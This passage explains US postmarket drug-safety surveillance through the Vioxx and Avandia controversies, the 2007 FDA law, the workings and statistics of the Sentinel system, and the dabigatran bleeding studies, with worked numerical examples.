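| Vioxx, any dose | 1.59 (1.10–2.32) | 1.34 (0.98–1.82) |
| Vioxx, 25 mg a day or less | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) | 1.23 (0.89–1.71) |
| Vioxx, more than 25 mg a day | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) | 3.00 (1.09–8.31) |
| Naproxen | 1.36 (1.06–1.75) | 1.14 (1.00–1.30) |

In the right-hand column, which compares users with people who had stopped taking painkillers more than 60 days earlier, the overall result for Vioxx is no longer statistically significant. The high-dose result is significant in both columns, but its range is wide because it is based on only 10 cases and 8 controls. The naproxen result is more solid, with 367 cases, and shows no protection, whereas Merck's explanation of VIGOR required a ratio near 0.2.

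Kaiser's records did not reliably show who smoked or took aspirin, so the researchers telephoned a sample of the controls. Among the 817 who answered, they found no significant differences between users of the different drugs. The study was independent of Vioxx's manufacturer, but Ray had interests in the outcome. The paper disclosed that he had consulted for Pfizer, which made the comparison drug, and for lawyers suing over Vioxx.

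### The dispute inside the FDA

Graham showed his supervisors a poster of the results on August 11, 2004, before a conference in France. In it he concluded that nobody should take high-dose Vioxx. The director of the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, suggested in an e-mail that Graham change this conclusion because the agency was not considering such a warning. Graham told the Senate that managers had threatened to keep him from presenting the poster. He also said that one of them called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on September 22, eight days before Merck withdrew the drug.

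Kweder gave a different account. She said reviewers had asked legitimate questions about the statistics and had pointed out that the label already limited the high dose to five days. Graham had then revised his conclusions voluntarily and presented the poster with a disclaimer that some of its views were the authors' own. The FDA had also asked him to write a full report quickly. Both accounts can be partly true. Reviewers are entitled to question a study whose high-dose finding rests on 18 people, but an e-mail citing the agency's plans does not raise a scientific objection.

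The argument became public that autumn. The FDA posted a memo by Graham after the *Wall Street Journal* printed parts of his study, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. The *Lancet* planned to publish the paper on November 17, the day before he testified, but the authors' side withdrew it on the 16th. HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease* reported that Graham said the agency had threatened him with "serious consequences." In early January the FDA told him he could publish, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*.

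Part of the dispute was over how many people Vioxx had harmed. In his memo, Graham used the Kaiser results to estimate 27,785 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths from 1999 to 2003. At the hearing he preferred a range of 88,000 to 139,000, which he got by applying the higher risks seen in VIGOR and APPROVe to everyone who took the drug in the United States. Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug center, called the estimates "junk science." They were rough, but even 27,785 cases would be a public health disaster. To get the larger range, Graham had to assume that the fivefold ratio in VIGOR, which was based on 24 heart attacks, was the true effect of the high dose, and that the doubling of risk found in long-term users of the ordinary dose applied to everyone else.

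Graham's deeper complaint was that the office that approved a drug also decided what to do if it proved dangerous, so acting against the drug meant admitting its own mistake. His own office could only try to persuade it. He told the senators that the FDA demanded 95% certainty that a drug was harmful before acting, though the studies needed for such certainty were often too large to run.

### Avandia and the trials on GSK's website

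The FDA had approved Avandia because it lowered blood sugar. Nobody had yet shown its effect on the heart, although heart disease is a leading cause of death in people with diabetes. The first widely noticed evidence came from outside both GSK, the drug's maker, and the FDA, and it depended on trial summaries that GSK had to post online because of a lawsuit over a different drug. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, accusing it of concealing trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children, and GSK agreed to post the summaries when it settled.

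Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and Kathy Wolski, a statistician there, searched that website and the FDA's files. Their paper, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (2007), combined 42 trials, many never published.

| Trials | Heart attacks on Avandia | Heart attacks in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| 40 smaller trials | 44 of 10,285 patients | 22 of 6,106 |
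| DREAM | 15 of 2,635 | 9 of 2,634 |
| ADOPT | 27 of 1,456 | 41 of 2,895 |

Nissen and Wolski compared patients on Avandia only with others in the same trial, because combining the trials' totals hides differences between them. The totals are 86 heart attacks in 14,376 patients on Avandia (0.60%) and 72 in 11,635 others (0.62%). However, ADOPT, which lasted years and had the highest rates, put twice as many patients in the comparison groups as on Avandia, and this raised the combined rate for the others. For each trial, Nissen and Wolski's method calculates how many heart attacks the Avandia group would have had if the drug made no difference, and subtracts this from the actual number. It then adds up the differences and divides the total by its variance, a measure of how far chance alone could move it. The result is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

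Across the 42 trials, the Avandia groups had about 13 more heart attacks than expected if the drug had no effect, with a variance of about 36. Dividing 13 by 36 gives 0.36, the natural logarithm of an odds ratio of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03–1.98). The odds ratio for death from heart disease or stroke was 1.64 (0.98–2.74).

Thirteen extra heart attacks is a small number, and critics objected to the method for several reasons. The calculation left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack, which might have favored the drug. Later in 2007, George Diamond, Leon Bax and Sanjay Kaul reanalyzed the data in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* using methods that could include such trials, and found a smaller increase that was not statistically significant. Most of the trials were also designed to measure blood sugar, so their investigators had no common procedure for confirming heart attacks.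 Nissen and Wolski had only summaries of the trials, which did not show when each event happened.

GSK made these points too, and said long trials were a better guide. But it had combined its own trials before Nissen did, found about 30% more cases of heart attack, angina and related problems on Avandia, and given the analysis to the FDA in 2006. It had also commissioned a study of insurance records, which found no increase. The agency was still weighing this evidence when Nissen and Wolski's paper appeared in May 2007. That July its advisers voted 20 to 3 that Avandia raised the risk of such heart problems, and 22 to 1 that it should stay on sale. In November the FDA added a boxed warning, its strongest warning.

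### Restrictions imposed and lifted

GSK's best evidence was RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients who added either Avandia or another standard drug to their existing treatment. After an average of five and a half years, 321 patients on Avandia had been hospitalized for or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 323 in the other group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates over time, was 0.99 (0.85–1.16). For heart attacks alone it was 1.14 (0.80–1.63), a range compatible with both no effect and the increase Nissen and Wolski had reported. Heart failure, a known side effect, was about twice as common on Avandia.

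Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking which drug, a weakness that the trial's size could not correct. A doctor who believes a drug is safe may be slower to refer an unclear case of chest pain to the committee that decides what counts as a heart attack. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, examined the trial's case records and argued that mistakes in handling them had favored Avandia.

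Graham, meanwhile, had studied the records of 227,571 older Americans in Medicare, the federal insurance program. Those who started Avandia had more strokes, heart failure and deaths than those who started pioglitazone, a similar drug, but not significantly more heart attacks. In September 2010 the FDA restricted Avandia to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs, and European regulators suspended it.

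The FDA also told GSK to have independent experts judge RECORD's cases again. A team at the Duke Clinical Research Institute did so without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and its results closely matched the originals. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke was 0.95 (0.78–1.17). The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in November 2013 and the rest in 2015.

GSK could reasonably say that its trial had been right and that an alarming analysis of weak data had ruined a useful drug. But the second review could only judge events that the investigators had recorded, and it could not remove the effects of their knowing which drug each patient took. GSK had also damaged its own credibility. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to report safety data on Avandia to the FDA.

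### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

After Merck withdrew Vioxx, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to examine the whole drug safety system. Its report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, came out in September 2006, eight months before Nissen and Wolski's paper.

The committee found that the FDA had great power over a company before approving its drug, but little afterward. Except in special cases, such as drugs approved early on a laboratory measure, it could ask for further studies but not order them. Companies often promised such studies to win approval, but by the FDA's own count, about two-thirds of the outstanding studies had not begun. The agency also had to negotiate the wording of new warnings with companies. Its main threat was to take a drug off the market, which was too drastic for most problems. The committee wanted Congress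 to let the FDA order studies, require warnings and restrict distribution, and to enforce these powers with fines.

The committee judged the adverse event database useful but insufficient. It recommended that the FDA gain regular access to large collections of health records, and that government and industry jointly plan and pay for studies to confirm suspected harms. It also said the drug center was short of money and divided by the kind of conflict Graham had described, and proposed giving the safety staff a formal share in decisions about drugs already on sale. Congress's auditors had reached a similar view in GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006). According to Consumer Reports' *Drug Safety*, they found that the FDA had no criteria for deciding which safety actions to take or when.

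### The FDA Amendments Act

President George W. Bush signed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act on September 27, 2007. It adopted much of the Institute's advice on powers and data but left decisions about approved drugs with the center that had approved them.

The law gave the FDA two years to work with public, academic and private organizations to develop methods for linking and analyzing safety data from many sources. The agency then had one more year to set up procedures for "active" surveillance, in which it searches health records for harm without waiting for someone to report it. The system was to cover at least 25 million patients by July 1, 2010 and 100 million by July 1, 2012. The law named the kinds of data to use, including private insurance claims, records of drug purchases and federal records such as Medicare's. It also barred the FDA from disclosing information that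 could identify a patient. It left the agency to work out how to search competing insurers' records without collecting them all in one place.

The targets are set in numbers of patients, which is a crude measure. Kaiser had six million members, but Graham found only 18 cases and controls on high-dose Vioxx. A system sixteen times as large would, other things being equal, have found nearly 300. But more patients would not supply missing information on smoking or aspirin use, so a result from 100 million people could be more precise and still confounded.

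On company studies, the FDA may now order a sponsor to investigate a drug after approval for any of three purposes:

- to assess a known serious risk
- to assess signals of a serious risk
- to look for an unexpected serious risk when the available data suggest there could be one

If the drug is already on sale, the agency needs new safety information to use this power. A sponsor that misses its deadlines without good cause faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million in a single proceeding if the violations continue. The fines alone would have been little threat to the maker of a drug like Vioxx, which earned more than $2.5 billion a year. The law also set deadlines for negotiating changes to safety warnings, after which the FDA can order the changes.

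The FDA can order a study only after finding that its own sources, the adverse event reports and the new surveillance system, will not be sufficient to answer the question. It can order a clinical trial, which is slower and more expensive, only after finding that a study without random assignment will not be sufficient either.

If these rules had applied to Vioxx in 2001, the FDA would first have asked whether its adverse event reports could show that the drug caused heart attacks. They could not, because heart attacks are too common. The agency would then have considered insurance records. It could have used them to test whether naproxen protected the heart, as the Kaiser study did, and, with enough patients, to measure the risk of the high dose. If it still doubted the answer because of differences in smoking or aspirin use, it could have ordered Merck to run a placebo-controlled trial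 with heart attacks as the main outcome, which could have begun in 2001.

The rule protects companies from paying for studies that the government could do itself. It also reduces the FDA's power over sponsors as the agency's own system improves, because the FDA cannot order a company to study a question that the system can answer. In September 2007 the system did not yet exist, so the FDA could easily make the finding of insufficiency.

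The same law also required companies to post the results of most trials of approved drugs on a public government website, so that later researchers would not have to depend on a lawsuit to see them, as Nissen had with Avandia.

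## How a Sentinel study works

Congress told the FDA in 2007 to search the health records of 100 million patients, but insurers held most of those records. According to *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*, a small group of FDA staff chose to work through contracts rather than try to write regulations, so they had to persuade insurers to volunteer. They did this by letting the insurers help design the system. In the resulting system, each insurer keeps its own patients' records and shares little more than totals.

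### From the pilot to routine use

The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008. In 2009 it chose the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, a research institute linked to a Massachusetts insurer, to lead a five-year pilot called Mini-Sentinel. About 200 epidemiologists, doctors, statisticians and data specialists from 27 institutions worked on it.

*Developing the Sentinel System*, an early account of the pilot, reports that it covered more than 60 million people. By July 2014 the database covered more than 178 million, according to *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries*, a study that used it. The FDA began moving to a full system that September and officially launched it in February 2016. The core of the system is Active Risk Identification and Analysis (ARIA), the standardized data and standard programs that the agency uses to meet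 the 2007 mandate.

As of April 2024, the system was collecting new data on 128.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). Including past members, its records covered 1.3 billion person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year). By October 2025, the figures had risen to 138.7 million people and 1.5 billion person-years, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025).

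Sentinel's totals slightly overstate how many people it covers, because someone who changes insurers may get a new identifier and be counted as two patients, each with a short history. The 2025 figures average less than four years of records per patient, which is long enough to detect a rash or a stomach bleed but too short for most cancers.

### Why the data stay with the partners

Sentinel's data partners include national insurers such as Aetna and Humana, several regional branches of Kaiser Permanente, and two universities that hold Medicare or Medicaid records. The partners keep their own data, mainly for privacy according to the official explanation, since the FDA cannot disclose names it does not receive. In a privacy assessment, the FDA (2025) also gives the practical reason that each insurer's records have peculiarities, and partners who analyze their own data can help interpret strange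 results. Insurers that compete for the same customers would probably have refused to pool their files anyway.

FDA scientists cannot browse the records, so they have to send out another program to test each new idea. Each organization can also choose whether to return the results of a query, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Protects Privacy & Security*.

### One question, step by step

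Before anyone can query the records, the partners have to make them comparable. One insurer may store "female" as "F" and another as "2". Each partner converts a copy of its records to the Sentinel Common Data Model, a set of tables with the same columns and formats for every partner. The tables cover enrollment, prescriptions, medical visits, diagnoses and procedures. During the conversion, the partner removes or masks anything that directly identifies a patient.

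Researchers need the enrollment table to interpret an absence of claims. A patient with no hospital claims in 2023 may have been healthy or insured elsewhere, and only the enrollment dates can distinguish these cases.

Partners then run a program that checks more than 900 features of the converted data. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes three levels of checks. Software looks for missing values or tables, then for contradictions between tables. Staff at the Sentinel Operations Center, which coordinates the network, compare the new data with the previous batch and question the partner about unexplained changes. No study can use the data until the center approves them.

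Now suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new injection for rheumatoid arthritis leads to more serious infections than an older one. Both drugs are invented. The study would go through these steps:

1. FDA scientists write a study design and submit it to the Operations Center.
2. The center turns the design into a program, mostly by choosing settings in standard code that it has already written for such studies.
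3. It sends the program to the partners with suitable data. A recent comparison of blood thinners, *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, used four national insurers and one state Medicaid partner.
4. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and sends back results, usually as totals. If a study needs rows for individual patients, the partner first strips out direct identifiers.
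5. The center combines the results and sends the FDA a report, which then goes on a public website.

The patients do not have to consent, because the FDA conducts these studies as public health surveillance and the data carry no names.

Many queries only count things, such as how many people take a drug or how often an illness occurs. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA ran just over a hundred of these descriptive analyses and fewer than half as many comparisons between drugs.

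The FDA publishes the results of every ARIA analysis, and the program code for those that test whether a drug causes harm, so outsiders can run the same code on their own data. This partly solves a problem with company studies, where readers cannot tell which analyses the company tried and dropped. But published code shows only the analysis that someone chose to publish. A protocol registered in advance would show what the researchers had planned, and *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* (Desai, Matheny and colleagues, 2021) proposed making such registration easier.

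### Deciding whom to count

A badly designed program will produce the same wrong answer at every partner, so most of the thinking goes into the design.

The arthritis study would count only new users, meaning patients who start one of the two injections after, say, a year of enrollment without a prescription for either. Counting everyone taking the drugs on a given day would leave out people who had already been harmed and stopped, though it would be easier. If 1,000 patients start an injection and 30 get a serious infection in the first month and stop, a study of patients still taking it in the second month misses all 30.

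Starting follow-up at the first prescription also means that everything the program uses to describe a patient, such as earlier illnesses and other drugs, comes from before the treatment and so cannot be a result of it. Limiting the study to new users makes it smaller, though Sentinel usually still has enough patients. Some patients are wrongly counted as new users because they took the drug under a previous insurer.

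The study would compare these patients with people starting another drug for the same disease, called an active comparator. Arthritis patients who take no drug would be a poor comparison group because many have mild disease. Graham's team compared Vioxx with celecoxib for similar reasons. This design measures only relative risk, so if both injections cause infections equally often, the study will find no difference, however dangerous they are. Merck's VIGOR trial had a similar ambiguity.

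The program also needs a definition of a serious infection. Diagnosis codes exist for billing, and a doctor may enter "pneumonia" to justify an X-ray that then rules it out. A stricter definition might require a hospital stay with an infection as the main diagnosis. Researchers test the definition by reading the medical charts of a sample of the patients it identifies. The share who had the illness is the definition's positive predictive value (PPV).

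False cases usually make a dangerous drug look safer. Suppose 40 patients in one group and 20 in another of the same size really had an infection, a ratio of 2. Adding ten false cases to each group changes the counts to 50 and 30 and lowers the ratio to 1.67.

A good PPV in one group of patients may not hold in another. The Sentinel Operations Center cites a claims definition for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, with a PPV of 90.0% (95% confidence interval 81.7–98.3%). But the FDA considered it too imprecise for studies of patients with multiple sclerosis and wanted either a review of their charts or a definition developed in such patients. The caution makes sense because multiple sclerosis also damages the brain, and doctors can confuse the two diseases. The PPV also doesn't measure how many cases the definition misses. If it misses the same share in both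 groups being compared, the ratio of their rates is unaffected, but the rates themselves are too low.

### Combining three partners' counts

Suppose two insurers and a partner holding Medicare records run the arthritis program. Each needs to send back only four numbers, the count of infections and the total person-years for each drug. The rate ratio is the infection rate per person-year on the new drug divided by the rate on the older one.

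| Partner | New drug: infections | New drug: person-years | Older drug: infections | Older drug: person-years | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 272 | 10,000 | 360 | 20,000 | 1.51 |
| Insurer B | 120 | 5,000 | 270 | 15,000 | 1.33 |
| Medicare | 272 | 5,000 | 180 | 5,000 | 1.51 |
| Sum of all three | 664 | 20,000 | 810 | 40,000 | 1.64 |

The 1.64 in the bottom row can't be a correct summary, because it is higher than the ratio at any partner. Medicare patients are older and get more infections on either drug, and they make up a larger share of the new drug's users than of the other drug's. Adding up the columns therefore counts the effect of age as an effect of the drug.

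The solution, as in Nissen and Wolski's analysis of the Avandia trials, is to make the comparison within each group first, here within each partner. For each partner, the center multiplies the infections on the new drug by the older drug's share of the person-years, and the infections on the older drug by the new drug's share. It then adds up each set of products and divides:

New drug: 272 × 20/30 + 120 × 15/20 + 272 × 5/10 = 407.3

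Older drug: 360 × 10/30 + 270 × 5/20 + 180 × 5/10 = 277.5

Combined rate ratio: 407.3 ÷ 277.5 = 1.47

This is the Mantel–Haenszel method. The 95% confidence interval is 1.32 to 1.63, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The new drug appears to raise the risk of serious infection by almost half.

Partners can also take part in more complicated calculations without sending patient records. In distributed regression, each partner computes sums from its own data, and the center adds them up and sends back an improved estimate. They repeat this exchange until the estimate stops changing much. *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis* describes software that automates this exchange of files. The software was developed within Sentinel when it had 18 partners.

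### When the sicker patients get the new drug

Doctors often save a new drug for patients whose disease has not responded to older ones. People with severe rheumatoid arthritis get more infections than people with mild disease, partly because many of them take steroids, which weaken the immune system. Here are the same infections and person-years, split by severity, with the rate per 1,000 person-years in brackets:

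| Patients | New drug | Older drug |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer A, severe | 240 in 6,000 (40) | 200 in 4,000 (50) |
| Insurer A, milder | 32 in 4,000 (8) | 160 in 16,000 (10) |
| Insurer B, severe | 100 in 2,500 (40) | 150 in 3,000 (50) |
| Insurer B, milder | 20 in 2,500 (8) | 120 in 12,000 (10) |
| Medicare, severe | 240 in 3,000 (80) | 100 in 1,000 (100) |
| Medicare, milder | 32 in 2,000 (16) | 80 in 4,000 (20) |

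In every row, the new drug's infection rate is lower by a fifth. Applying the Mantel–Haenszel method to these six groups instead of three gives a rate ratio of 0.80 (0.72–0.89). The drug seemed to cause infections in the first analysis and seems to prevent them in this one. Both results are statistically significant, and both come from the same patients with the same outcomes.

The center could not have found this in the first twelve numbers it received, because the program has to split patients by severity before the partners add them up. The FDA must either plan for severity at the start or send out a second program.

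Insurance records do not include the severity of someone's arthritis, but they contain clues to it, such as steroid prescriptions, earlier drugs and visits to specialists. There may be dozens of these clues, and a separate row for every combination would leave most rows almost empty. Researchers usually solve this with a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with a given history would receive the new drug instead of the older one.

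If each patient at insurer A was followed for one year, 6,000 of the 10,000 patients with severe disease received the new drug, so their score is 0.6. Among the milder cases, 4,000 of 20,000 received it, so their score is 0.2. Researchers can compare patients with similar scores, which here gives the same groups as the rows of the table. They can also give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them, which is called inverse probability of treatment weighting. Each severe patient on the new drug counts as 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67 people, and each severe patient on the older drug counts as 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. After weighting, both drugs have the equivalent of 10,000 severe and 20,000 milder patients, so differences in severity no longer distort the comparison.

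But a propensity score can balance only what the records contain. If the claims did not distinguish severe from mild arthritis, every patient at insurer A would have the same score, and the study would produce the misleading ratio of 1.47, with a narrow confidence interval that makes it look reliable.

Researchers can look for such hidden differences by testing for an effect that the drug could not have. If patients on the new injection also had more traffic injuries, the two groups would probably differ in some way the records don't show. Epidemiologists call these tests negative controls. Good ones are hard to find by hand, so the FDA is testing software to search for them, work it expects to finish by September 2027.

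### Checking again as data arrive

When a drug is new, the FDA may want to check for harm every few months instead of waiting years for enough patients. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% significance threshold, a single test of a harmless drug has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If researchers test five times as the data accumulate and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, and with twenty tests it is about 25%.

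Sequential analysis sets a stricter threshold for each check, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole series stays at 5%. With five evenly spaced checks, the threshold would be about 1.6% each time. A real harm therefore has to produce stronger evidence at each check, or takes longer to detect. Sentinel's standard programs can now rerun a study this way as new data come in. A demonstration on COVID-19 treatments produced a general protocol for future studies, and the Sentinel Operations Center concluded that the data and tools were well suited to such analyses.

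### Searching for harms nobody suspected

All these methods need someone to suggest a harm to test. An adverse event report can suggest one, but only if a patient or doctor connects the illness with the drug. The 2007 law also called for a system that could find unsuspected risks, and the FDA uses free software called TreeScan to look for them.

Diagnosis codes form a tree. Codes for ulcers in different parts of the gut sit on one branch, which is part of a larger branch for digestive diseases. At every level of the tree, TreeScan counts how often diagnoses occur after people start a drug and compares the count with the number expected if the drug had no effect.

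Grouping the codes matters because doctors may record one harm under several of them. Suppose five neighboring ulcer codes are each expected to have three cases by chance, and each has six. One code would have at least six by chance about one time in 12, which is unremarkable. But the branch as a whole has 30 cases where 15 are expected, and a total at least that high would occur by chance only about once in 2,400 times.

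Because TreeScan examines thousands of twigs and branches, some results that extreme will turn up by chance. It therefore simulates many datasets in which the drug has no effect and records the most extreme result in each. It raises an alert only when a result in the real data is more extreme than nearly all of those.

The expected number can come from patients on a comparison drug, with propensity scores to balance the groups. It can also come from the same patients in a self-controlled design, which compares a period soon after each patient starts the drug with a later period. Lifelong traits such as genes can't distort the result, because each patient is compared with themselves. The method suits harms that appear quickly, but not those that develop over years.

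In 2022 the FDA tried TreeScan on three drugs, each with at least 25,000 new users, and looked at every kind of diagnosis except cancers and pregnancy problems. For semaglutide it flagged nausea, vomiting, diarrhea and constipation, all known side effects. It also flagged obesity and sleep apnea, which are much more likely to be reasons for taking the drug, or conditions that accompany those reasons, than effects of the drug. For erenumab, a migraine drug, one alert was for disease of the blood vessels in the brain. FDA staff reviewed the medical histories behind that alert and thought the drug was an unlikely cause.

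The agency now uses the method routinely, mainly on new drugs with many users. As of the 2025 assessment, two alerts had led it to open its formal process for new safety signals, and it closed both at the preliminary stage. The results have mostly matched what trials had already shown, which may mean that the drugs have no large hidden risks. But known side effects such as nausea are easy to detect, and the method has not yet been shown to find a serious harm before anyone else does.

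### What insurance claims leave out

An insurance claim shows that a doctor ordered a liver test but not whether the liver was failing, because laboratories bill for a test whatever its result. Some data partners also supply results. The Sentinel Initiative counts 83.3 million patients with at least one test result, about a fifth of those with both medical and drug coverage in the database. That result may not be from the test or the year a study needs.

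Drugs bought without a prescription generate no insurance claim. A similar gap led the Kaiser researchers to telephone people about aspirin. The Sentinel Operations Center notes that clinicians' records also have this gap and doubts that the present system can close it.

Claims can also miss deaths. A hospital's bill may show that a patient died there, but someone who dies suddenly at home may stop appearing in the claims, like someone who has changed jobs and insurers. This is a serious problem for studies of heart drugs, because many fatal heart attacks happen outside hospitals. In 2024 Sentinel linked its Medicare and Medicaid records, and those of some patients at two national insurers, to the National Death Index, which raised the number of records with a cause of death from 4.2 million to nearly 82.4 million. The cause is still missing for most other patients.

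Claims record a delivery but not a conception, so Sentinel's programs have to estimate when a pregnancy began. A two-week error can change whether a prescription appears to fall before or during the weeks when the baby's heart forms. Until an update in 2023 or 2024, the standard program did not cover pregnancies that ended in stillbirth or other losses. This was a large gap because some drugs cause such losses.

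A baby's insurance record is separate from the mother's. Sentinel's partners match the two, mainly through the family's subscriber number, and had linked 13.5 million deliveries by October 2025. The match often fails when mother and baby have different insurers.

### Adding the medical record

Clinicians' notes and test results could fill several of these gaps. In 2019 Congress required the FDA to add electronic health records for at least 10 million people, and the agency set up the Sentinel Innovation Center to work out how. A hospital's records don't show prescriptions filled or emergencies treated elsewhere, so the center links them to insurance claims.

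The network covers more than 21 million people through two commercial data companies and 4.5 million through four research institutions, including Duke and Vanderbilt. Participating organizations must be able to share raw data with the center's researchers under agreements on its use, which partly departs from the original arrangement with insurers. The network is much smaller than the claims database, which makes rare harms harder to find.

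Researchers can get around the size problem by using the linked records to correct a larger study. In the arthritis example, they could use the notes of a few thousand patients to compare disease severity between users of the two drugs, then adjust the larger study's result for the difference. This works only if those few thousand patients resemble the rest.

Sometimes the correction is unnecessary. One Innovation Center project used simulations based on real patients to compare two drugs that help people stop smoking. Claims contain little information about suicidal thoughts, body weight, blood pressure or how much someone smokes, but adjusting for what they do contain left almost no bias from any of these factors. The finding applies only to that pair of drugs, and the simulation could test only for recorded confounders.

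Much of the useful detail is in free text, so the center is testing language-processing software to turn doctors' notes into data that a program can count. Its largest test concerned montelukast, an asthma drug whose label warns of serious psychiatric effects. Annotators marked up 4,200 notes to train the software, which then processed more than 17 million notes on about 109,000 patients. Adding the coded parts of the health records to the claims moderately increased the number of patients with a documented psychiatric event, and adding the free text increased it considerably, so many of these events could not be identified from the claims alone.

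The software is more accurate for some outcomes than others. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, a Vanderbilt project scored about 0.77 for finding suicide attempts in notes but only 0.31 for sleep-related behaviors. In another project, researchers used linked records to study acute pancreatitis in patients taking a class of diabetes drugs, a question the FDA had judged ARIA unable to answer. With these records, they could identify the illness more accurately and account for smoking and heavy drinking. They concluded that an increased risk was unlikely.

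Matheny, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Enhancing Postmarketing Surveillance of Medical Products With Large Language Models* that large language models might also extract harms, diagnoses and confounders from text, though they may need extra training to match the existing software. One of their worries is that a model could invent a side effect when reading a patient's notes, creating a false signal that the FDA would spend time and money investigating. The FDA's privacy assessment for Sentinel, completed in December 2025, lists one AI tool, Google Analytics, which gathers statistics on website visitors.

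## Cases where reports, insurance records and company trials disagreed

Since Sentinel's pilot began, adverse event reports, insurance records and company trials have several times led to different conclusions about the same harm. The cases below are in roughly chronological order. Sentinel's result was not always the best one, and in two cases the manufacturer's own trial was probably closer to the truth.

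### Dabigatran and bleeding

Atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, lets clots form in the heart that can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. For half a century doctors prevented these strokes mainly with warfarin, which requires regular blood tests because too little fails to stop clots and too much causes bleeding. In October 2010 the FDA approved dabigatran (Pradaxa), which Boehringer Ingelheim sold as a replacement that did not need these tests.

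The approval of dabigatran rested on RE-LY, a company trial with 18,000 patients. Major bleeding was about equally common on warfarin and on 150 mg of dabigatran twice a day, the main dose sold in the United States. According to *A new era of stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, patients on that dose had significantly more bleeding in the stomach and intestines than patients on warfarin, but fewer fatal brain hemorrhages (13 compared with 32).

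In 2011 the FDA received 3,781 reports of serious events in people taking dabigatran, including 542 deaths, according to Journal Watch (2012). That was more than for any other drug. Warfarin came second, with 1,106 serious events and 72 deaths. The FDA (2011) warned that comparing reports for the two drugs had little value. Warfarin had been on sale for more than 50 years and was well known to cause bleeding, so doctors and patients had little reason to report another case.

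The FDA used the Mini-Sentinel pilot to measure bleeding rates. Data partners counted hospital diagnoses of gut and brain bleeding in people with atrial fibrillation who started dabigatran or warfarin between October 2010 and December 2011. In November the FDA (2012) announced that gut bleeding was 1.6 to 2.2 times as frequent on warfarin as on dabigatran, and brain bleeding 2.1 to 3.0 times as frequent. Agency officials repeated the finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the following March. Husten (2013), in *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran*, quotes them calling the surge of reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting."

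The officials also acknowledged that they had not adjusted the rates for confounding or checked medical records, according to MM+M (2013). This was a serious weakness because doctors gave the two drugs to different kinds of patients. *Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants* describes 79,265 people who started dabigatran or warfarin. Those on dabigatran tended to be younger, with healthier kidneys and less history of gut bleeding. Before any adjustment, they had 48 major bleeds per 1,000 person-years, compared with 78 for warfarin users. Much of dabigatran's apparent advantage could therefore have come from differences between the patients.

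The FDA called the Mini-Sentinel result consistent with RE-LY. In both, dabigatran looked no worse than warfarin for bleeding overall, but they had opposite results for gut bleeding, and only RE-LY had assigned the drugs at random.

David Graham, who had led the Kaiser study of Vioxx, then led a larger study for the FDA of the records of more than 134,000 Medicare patients. His team matched new users of the two drugs by propensity score. The FDA (2014) announced the results in May 2014, and the full paper came out in 2015. The rates below are per 1,000 person-years.

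| Outcome | Dabigatran | Warfarin | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major gut bleeding | 34.2 | 26.5 | 1.28 (1.14–1.44) |
| Brain hemorrhage | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.34 (0.26–0.46) |
| Stroke caused by a clot | 11.3 | 13.9 | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) |
| Heart attack | 15.7 | 16.9 | 0.92 (0.78–1.08) |
| Death | 32.6 | 37.8 | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) |

If 1,000 such patients took dabigatran instead of warfarin for a year, about eight more would have a major gut bleed, six fewer would bleed into the brain and five fewer would die. The FDA still considered the drug's benefits greater than its risks and did not change its label. Other researchers, also using Medicare records, found a larger increase in gut bleeding (hazard ratio 1.85) and a similar reduction in brain bleeding, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Risk of Bleeding With Dabigatran in Atrial Fibrillation*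 (2014).

The FDA suggested that age might explain why its two studies disagreed about gut bleeding. Everyone in the Medicare study was at least 65, compared with about two-thirds of the 10,600 dabigatran users in Mini-Sentinel, and RE-LY had shown that the extra risk of gut bleeding grows with age. But age is unlikely to be the whole explanation. NEJM Clinician gives a gut-bleeding rate of 1.6 per 100,000 days of treatment in the Mini-Sentinel analysis. If that is the dabigatran rate, as it appears to be, it equals about 6 per 1,000 person-years, a sixth of the Medicare rate. The gap is so wide that the two studies probably also defined gut bleeding differently.

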